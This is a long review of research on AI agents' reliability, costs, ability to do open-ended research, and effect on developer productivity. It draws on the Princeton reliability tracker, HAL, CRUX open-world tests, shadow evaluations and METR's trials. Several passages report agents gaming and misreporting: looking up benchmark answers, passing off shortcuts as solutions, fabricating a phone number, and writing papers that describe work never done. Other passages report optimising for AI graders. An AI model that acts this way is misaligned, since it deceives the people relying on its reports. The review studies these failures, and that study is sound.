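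The gain in predictability may largely result from higher accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be 90% confident would see its Brier score rise from 0.45 to 0.80 as its accuracy rose from 33% to 77%, without getting any better at recognizing its own failures. Discrimination avoids this problem by measuring the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, so guessing scores 0.5. It averages 0.60 for the five least accurate agents and 0.67 for the five most accurate, and on GAIA it has mostly worsened in newer models. Discrimination is better evidence for the Princeton view than the overall score is, because an agent that can't recognize its own failures can't tell a person when to step in.

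Larger models were also often no more consistent than smaller ones from the same company. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their behaviour varies more. They found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order. High consistency is worth little unless the agent is also accurate. The least accurate agent in the tracker has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, presumably because it fails nearly every time.

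This is consistent with METR's finding that 80% time horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons, because an 80% success rate is still an average and these metrics are meant to measure what the average leaves out.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper*, their post about the study, that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

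These two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. If reliability rose from 0.73 to 0.85 in two years, a straight line would take it to 1 after another two and a half years. If unreliability instead shrank by the same proportion every two years, reliability would be 0.92 after two more years and 0.95 after four. The existing data cover too short a period to show which assumption is right. A score of 0.95 would also be hard to interpret in practice, because the index averages several quantities and is not the chance that a job goes well.

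### Whether the lag applies to coding

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench is a coding test, which limits what the study can show about coding agents. A coding agent can run tests and read error messages, so it gets more feedback than an agent searching the web. Rabanser and colleagues think reliability improved more on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured. If so, reliability may also be improving faster in routine programming than on GAIA.

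GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which implies an outcome consistency of at least 0.67. That is within the range of 0.55 to 0.87 on the Princeton tracker. The coding agent was therefore not obviously more consistent than the agents on the tracker, although this is only one model on tasks of one length.

Costs vary between runs too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had eight models attempt 500 coding tasks four times each and counted the tokens they used, which are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Token use varied widely between runs of the same task, and most on the expensive tasks. A company may therefore be unable to predict an agent's bill even when it knows exactly which tasks the agent will do.

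The Princeton results also depend on how the team ran the agents. It used one scaffold per benchmark, and the CORE-Bench results show that a different scaffold can nearly double a model's accuracy. Its GAIA agents could originally find the answers in a file they had access to or on public websites, but the team blocked these routes for the final version. It also corrected the outcome-consistency formula, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero. The preprint's uncorrected scores of 30% to 75% made agents look considerably less consistent than they were.

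Different weights would change the size of the lag, because the most accurate agents in the tracker score only 0.05 higher than the least accurate on consistency but 0.25 higher on predictability. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they are unlikely to have picked weights to produce a lag. They also accept that some metrics don't suit every job. For example, few programmers would care whether an agent edits a file before or after writing a test, though an auditor might.

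The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list for agents that act on outside systems. For programmers, it may matter more than any of the twelve metrics. Software projects keep a history of every change, so undoing a bad edit usually takes seconds. Replit's case was serious because a deleted database is much harder to restore than a deleted line of code.

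### Checking and retrying

An unreliable agent can be very useful if someone or something catches its errors. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the American standards agency NIST, attributes the wide adoption of coding assistants partly to human review of the code before it takes effect. It says that agents will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for autonomous work where mistakes are very harmful, such as in critical infrastructure, and that no current agent comes close. Most programming, including most AI research, can tolerate a much higher error rate.

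Automatic checks are more relevant to autonomy because they don't require a person's time. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of success on each run and a test catches every failure, three attempts raise its success rate to 99.2%, but an agent that always fails at the same fifth of its tasks gains nothing from retrying. So with a good enough test, the inconsistency that lowers an agent's reliability score is an advantage.

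But automatic tests for code are not that good. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of writing a good patch, a 30% chance of writing a bad one that passes and a 40% chance of failing the tests. If it can try up to five times, stopping at the first pass, its score rises from 60% to 99%. The share of tasks with a good patch rises only from 30% to about 49%, and half of the patches that pass are still bad, however many times the agent retries.

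Retrying can also make a simple agent look as capable as an elaborate one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, found that on short programming problems, simple methods such as running a model again when its code failed the example tests matched agents that cost far more. The models in that study are obsolete, but the problem with comparing scores alone remains. A complicated scaffold may score higher only because it makes more attempts, which a simple agent could make for less money.

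If an automatic test catches every failure and attempts are independent, the average cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $2.50 per completed task. One that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $6.25. The less accurate agent costs less here, even though it would rank lower on most leaderboards. If a person has to check each attempt, the more accurate agent can easily become the cheaper one, because it needs half as many checks per completed task.

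### A leaderboard that counts cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports cost alongside accuracy for nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so many published scores were not comparable.

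For each benchmark, HAL shows which agents are on the "Pareto frontier", where no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Token prices also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

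Higher reasoning effort, which costs more because it lets a model produce more text before it answers, reduced accuracy in most runs. This is surprising, since AI companies rely heavily on longer reasoning to improve their models. But the team compared effort levels for only a few models, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed just 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, which often reason for much longer.

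Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the records of runs on four benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some had booked a flight with the wrong credit card. In another benchmark, the instruction "not to guess" lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes found the right answer but declined to give it because it wasn't sure. Counting only correct answers therefore gives developers a reason to train agents to guess, which makes the agents less predictable.

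### The price of completed work

Researchers disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper, partly because they measure different prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares two ways of tracking the price per token from January 2025 to July 2026. The first follows each model's own price from month to month and shows a fall of about 7% a year. The second estimates the price of a fixed level of quality and shows a fall of roughly 40% a year. The second fall is larger because companies rarely cut an existing model's price by much and instead release a better model at a similar price, which the first method does not count as a price cut.

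Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell even faster, by a factor of about five to ten each year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token, so a model that needs fewer tokens also counts as cheaper.

Neither trend shows that the newest capabilities are getting cheaper to use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much of the recent progress comes from spending more computing power on each task, in which case the cost of the best performance may be rising. Epoch AI emphasizes that once a model reaches a given level of performance, that level quickly becomes much cheaper. Both can be right. If the price per token falls by 40% but an agent uses three times as many tokens on a harder task, the attempt costs 1.8 times as much. A year or two later, another model may do the same task for much less.

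Ord's point matters most for forecasts of when agents will first be able to do AI research, since the first agents capable of it might be too expensive to run in large numbers. Epoch AI's point suggests that they would become cheap enough fairly soon. But prices per token or per benchmark leave out the cost of failed attempts and checking results. *The Price of Intelligence* treats the price of a completed task as a separate question, and can measure that price for only some of the months it covers.

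### When an agent is not worth running

An agent that can do a task may still cost more than it saves. Suppose a person checks its work and does the job themselves whenever the agent has failed. The agent is worth running only if

cost of the run + cost of checking < success rate × cost of a person doing the job.

If a job would take a person an hour at $100 an hour, an agent that costs $2 per run and succeeds 80% of the time saves money as long as checking its work takes less than 47 minutes. For a 15-minute job, the limit is about 11 minutes, or about six if the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Many short bug fixes probably take longer than that to check, because a reviewer has to understand the problem before judging the fix.

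Longer tasks leave much more time for checking. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a five-hour job and costs $20 to run, it saves money as long as checking takes less than two hours and 18 minutes. This supports the forecasters' case, since agents don't have to be reliable on long tasks to speed up research considerably, but the saving still depends on people checking the results.

If nobody checks the work, the cost of a mistake matters most. To be worth running, an agent that does the same $100 job for $2 needs a success rate of just over 50% if each mistake costs $200, but more than 99% if each costs $10,000. AI research includes both kinds of mistake. A program that crashes costs very little, but a wrong result that nobody notices could make a company spend weeks of computing time on a false lead.

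## Large real projects and open-ended research tasks

Researchers can run an agent hundreds of times only on tasks that someone has already cut to a manageable size. They can instead give it one large, real job and study closely what it does. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. Its 17 authors, including Narayanan, also started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly.

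They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Scores may rise faster than ability at messier work, because companies can train models on anything a program can grade. But an agent may also fail a task only because a website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. And nobody can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each of several hundred tasks, so benchmarks rarely show what an agent could do with a large budget. In an open-world evaluation, people can help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers judge the work mainly by reading the logs.

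These evaluations often have a sample size of one. Differences between results might reflect chance, so they are little use for comparing models. The logs can also run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so readers will miss things.

Human help also makes autonomy harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues sensibly want to know the most that agents can do under favourable conditions, because this gives early warning of what may soon be common. But an agent that succeeds after a person solves one hard step has not shown that it could do the job alone, so readers need to know exactly what the people did.

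### An app, a compiler and a browser

In the first CRUX experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app for breathing exercises and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team was less interested in the programming than in the other steps a developer has to complete: signing the app digitally, putting a privacy policy online, filling in compliance forms and submitting everything to Apple's reviewers.

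The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details it had received earlier, so a member of the team had to step in. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. People intervened four other times, but only because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up, such as a crash in the scaffold. They had spent about eight hours beforehand preparing the agent's computer and accounts.

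The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost about $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on the agent checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, without being instructed to, found a cheaper way to check, which reduced the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

One avoidable intervention in ten days is impressive, though the job was easy in some respects. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, even though the app's sound switch doesn't work, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could respond to criticism. The phone number is the more worrying error for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because it broke nothing and the team noticed it only when they later reviewed the logs.

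Other open-world evaluations have involved much more code. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and it passed a large share of the standard tests for compilers. A month earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser. The agents worked without interruption for a week and produced over a million lines of code.

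Neither product was ready for ordinary users. The browser could display only simple websites. Users who followed the standard instructions complained that the compiler failed on "hello world", a simple first program for beginners. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about these projects because the developers hadn't said what they were measuring. The results are very strong evidence that agents can work productively for days, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use.

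Both jobs also had an unusually clear definition of success. C has a written specification and large collections of tests, which people created long before the project began, so an agent writing a compiler can keep finding out what is still wrong. In a third project, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Later analyses found security weaknesses and attributed much of the success to tests and infrastructure that people had already built. Most software that companies want has no such tests until someone decides what the software should do.

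Research has even less of this kind of guidance. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked Claude Code and Codex to train a transformer to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, and both tried to pass off shortcuts as solutions. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the resulting model could carry out computations it had not seen in training. Someone who looked only at the successful run would greatly overestimate the agent's autonomy.

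### Shadow evaluations

Judging research is harder than judging an app. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. Sakana AI submitted three to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review in AI is very inconsistent. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a new committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 65%.

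*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a Princeton-led study, uses shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team found two suitable papers, both submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first task was to find out whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. The alarm had no access to the right answers, but it had to go off when new data made the model less accurate and stay silent when the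 data had changed harmlessly.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the general-purpose scaffold from the app experiment. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for computing power and full access to the web. It could hand work to subagents, and the team told it to get regular reviews of its drafts from AI systems. The team stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

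The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. This impressed both authors, who said the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early approaches. The personality agent also found something minor that its reviewer thought significant. Training a model on the style of a misaligned AI, without the harmful content, did not make it behave badly more generally.

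### Where the research went wrong

The agents' main weakness was poor judgement about what their experiments showed. The TabPFN agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage for this purpose. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The agent's own alternative scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

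The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", and measured them mainly by counting words associated with each trait. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, which doesn't show that the method is a useful way to control its personality.

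In 15 rounds of review, the subagent that judged both agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate test of automated research, concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

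Neither agent abandoned its approach and started over, although each had the time and money to. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026), they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

The agents also lost track of instructions as the days went on. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its credit for the best review tool available.

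The team summarizes these problems as five failures: poor judgement about what counts as publishable, uncreative responses to criticism, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources and drifting from instructions. Some members think the underlying cause is a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a scaffold that regularly forced a fresh start might help an agent that is locked in but would do little for one that lacks ideas. The quality of the opening hypotheses is some evidence that the agents weren't simply short of ideas.

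The team found no sign that either agent had faked or hidden results to make its paper more convincing. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

### How much two papers can show

Before the experiments, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median prediction gave an agent's paper a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept, and individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

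Two rejections should not change anyone's estimate of the success rate very much. If the papers are independent, both agents would fail 49% of the time if each had a 30% chance of success, and 81% of the time if each had a 10% chance. The result therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of less than two. It is stronger evidence against a high success rate such as 70%, at which both would fail only 9% of the time.

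The reasons for failure are more informative than the scores, but they depend on the judgement of people with a stake in the subject. Kapoor, Narayanan and the rest of the core team acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stephan Rabanser, another member of the team, co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in an aside he said he would leave out of a real review. These biases could easily move a score by a point. They are unlikely to explain two clear rejections, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers and the reviews identify specific errors that other experts can check.

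The scaffold is a more plausible explanation for the agents' poor results. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The earlier agents had underspent, but this one used its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tested ideas for most of that time and had little money left when it found something worth testing at scale. It did find a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it made no new contribution and its research was no better overall.

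This doesn't rule out that a much better scaffold would help. An outside expert mentioned in a Nature Portfolio report, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), thought tighter controls on the agent would solve some of the problems. The team had tried to automate this kind of improvement by asking Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to revise the scaffold after the pilot runs. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the research agents had done. The team could not use Fable for the research itself because Anthropic limits that model's ability to do advanced AI research. The best agents of mid-2026 may therefore have been better than these results suggest.

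Trend forecasters can also reasonably reply that the projects were too long, though length doesn't explain the failures very well. If the work behind a NeurIPS paper takes a researcher 500 hours, it is about five doublings beyond the 16-hour time horizon that METR measured for the best model in the spring of 2026. At METR's rate of growth since 2023, agents would need a little under two years to reach that length, so failure in 2026 roughly fits the trend. The agents did forget instructions as the runs went on, which may well be a problem of length, but they made their most damaging decisions in the first few hours, when they gave up good ideas because of weak experiments.

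A fairer comparison would have given another human researcher the same question and six days, since many good researchers might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper.

### Larger and newer tests

Later work has partly addressed the small sample. For Welleck's *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They listed the conditions a good follow-up paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

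According to Inc. Russia (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so the apparent rapid progress in this important respect rests partly on its grading of its own papers.

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the agents that failed every integrity check, but its two papers in the shadow evaluations were honest. This may be because the Princeton team had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work. The integrity checks may also have been stricter than the team's reading of the logs. If the instruction was responsible, a better scaffold could fix false reporting fairly easily, even if it didn't improve judgement.

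Epoch AI has reached similar conclusions with other methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports an early answer of "No" from a new test called InnovationEval. In February 2026, Epoch's Anson Ho had agents attempt three of his own work tasks, including writing an article in Epoch's style, and found that formatting errors and made-up facts still held them back. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six newer models on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Models can evidently top a benchmark-based index and still fall short in an ordinary research job, though Epoch's standard is high and a model could be very useful without meeting it.

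### Research with a score

Agents do far better when a program can check the answer, even if the problem is new and extremely hard. TheoPhysEval consists of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes its main result, that GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex without hints, got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Since the problems were unpublished, the agent can't simply have remembered the solutions, which makes it hard to argue that agents fail at research because they can only repeat what they have seen.

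Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about whether the formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting. Peter Woit of Columbia University calls the release a "slopocalypse" in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026).

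Woit was more interested in a physics paper that came out on the same day. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, picked an important problem outside his usual area and proposed a strategy. He revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and the model then led the proof. The model did an enormous amount of difficult, checkable work, and assistance this powerful may well let one physicist do what previously took several. But the model was not doing research alone, because Craig chose the problem and the general approach.

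Agents have had similar successes in AI research. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had a group of agents look for better ways to train a strong model using the judgements of a weaker one. The problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by how well the strong model performed afterwards, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that the agents reportedly did better than a limited human baseline. The agents worked for a long time on a real research problem, but Anthropic's researchers had already chosen the question and the measure of success, both of which the shadow evaluations left more open.

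A simpler example is Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch". An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, checks whether the score improved and tries again. After two days of this, training a model about as good as GPT-2 took 11% less time. The agent can make hundreds of mistakes without much harm, because it can use the score to decide which changes to discard. The TabPFN agent had no comparable way to find out that it had discarded a good idea.

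### How much AI research can a program score?

If most progress in AI comes from improving known metrics, the shadow evaluations may have little bearing on how soon AI research speeds up. The Princeton-led team acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the leading companies' work is open-ended, or whether the skills it tested are necessary for faster progress.

Programs can probably score a large share of AI research. AI companies care a great deal about making models cheaper to train and faster to run, and programs can measure both. A number can often show whether even a very original idea works. The transformer took considerable insight to invent, but translation scores showed its advantages. An agent with poor judgement might therefore find important ideas by trying a vast number of them, provided each test is cheap to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)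 reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete, unaided, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. However, such short tasks are usually parts of a plan that somebody else made.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on efficiency for this reason, but they doubt it will lead to explosive progress overall. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they argue that overcoming one obstacle tends to reveal another that nobody had planned for. For example, few people recognized the importance of good reinforcement learning environments until models began to benefit from them. An agent optimizing an existing score has no particular reason to notice that the field needs something new. Humans would still have to do that work, and by Amdahl's law it would limit the overall speed of progress.

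The cost of testing ideas also limits brute-force search. A five-minute experiment on a small model is cheap, but many improvements to small models disappear at larger sizes. A company can't afford thousands of full-scale training runs to find the improvements that last, so someone has to choose which few ideas to test at that scale. Agents did badly when the shadow evaluations tested them on a modest version of this decision.

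More research could also become scorable if AI systems became good at grading open-ended work. Companies could then train agents to satisfy the AI graders, much as they have trained coding agents to pass tests. The Princeton team saw a hint of this when AI reviewers kept rejecting its two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. In *Into the Unknown*, according to Inc. Russia, the scientists agreed with the AI judge's assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

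Training against a grader that is so often wrong would partly teach agents to exploit its mistakes, and the newest models may already show signs of this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra brilliant at extremely hard problems and very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what its user wanted. This is one person's impression of one model, but it fits the pattern in the more careful tests, where agents improve fastest at whatever their developers can measure.

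## Trials and company data on developers' output

Most programmers work alongside an agent rather than leaving it alone for six days, as the shadow evaluations did. Researchers can therefore also measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or organization's work. High uplift doesn't imply autonomy, because an assistant that needs constant direction can still double someone's speed. But researchers can measure uplift in people's actual jobs, which makes it a useful check on whether higher benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work.

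### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

The best-known experiment, now mostly of historical interest, is a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

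Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted their work for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer requested and reported their total time.

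The main strength of this design is that developers defined each task before the coin flip. AI can increase the number of pull requests or lines of code without more work getting done, because developers split jobs into smaller pieces or the code becomes wordier. Here METR measured how long each predefined task took. The finished work may still have differed somewhat, since developers wrote 47% more lines per predicted hour of work when they could use AI.

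In METR's trial, which covered 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a 39% saving, and outside machine-learning experts 38%. According to Fortune, METR's own researchers were also surprised by the result.

People had good reasons to expect a gain. Earlier trials had found that AI sped up programmers by 21% and 56%, although on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a time horizon of about an hour, and the developers' tasks took only two hours on average. The result doesn't fully fit the Princeton view either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliability to hold back adoption, but these developers willingly used a tool that slowed them down.

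METR labelled the screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge nobody had written down.

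The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew better. This fits METR's finding that agents on one of its own projects performed more like outside contractors than maintainers, since someone with five years' experience of a project has little use for a newcomer's help.

With only 16 developers, the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues also warn that AI might speed up people who work on small, new or unfamiliar projects. The more lasting result is probably the gap between what developers believed and what METR measured, because it casts doubt on surveys that ask programmers how much AI helps them.

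### The follow-up and the developers who declined

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published the results, covering more than 800 tasks. The last column of the table converts each change in time to an uplift factor.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
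|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speedup. METR also considers the results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

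Leaving out the tasks where AI saves the most time can hide much of its benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The overall saving is 26%, but METR measures only 10% if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial.

Other problems made the results hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

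METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The direction seems right, but the refusals are less convincing evidence of a large speedup than they may appear. Developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time. Some found working with it less effortful, which is a reason to prefer it even if it isn't faster.

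Chen and colleagues cite the first trial to support their warning about laboratory results, but METR's own update makes it a poor example of what current agents do.

Between February and April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked how much more value they produced with AI, not how much faster they worked, because the two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but that they would never have bothered to make without AI. METR's *Featured Research* gives the median self-reported gain as 1.4 to 2 times and warns that there are reasons to doubt its size.

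The first trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount such answers. Its developers believed their uplift was 1.25, but it was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents were equally far off, their true result would lie between a slight loss and a gain of about a third. This is only an illustration, because the respondents answered a different question about much better tools.

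### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid the problem of refusals, because nobody has to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer and did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

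The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, if a new user's output rose by 50% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be about 36% (1.50 / 1.10 = 1.36).

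He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their basic model puts the average gain after adoption at 42%, but two methods that compare users only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI put it at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these two methods understate the gain because they treat the company-wide surge in output in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

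A target based on pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller requests. They apparently didn't do this much, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and developers added more features and bug fixes, not only routine maintenance. This is fairly good evidence that developers weren't simply gaming the target. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how valuable the extra code was.

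The gain also depended on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This difference may partly explain why METR found a slowdown on mature projects while other researchers found large gains elsewhere.

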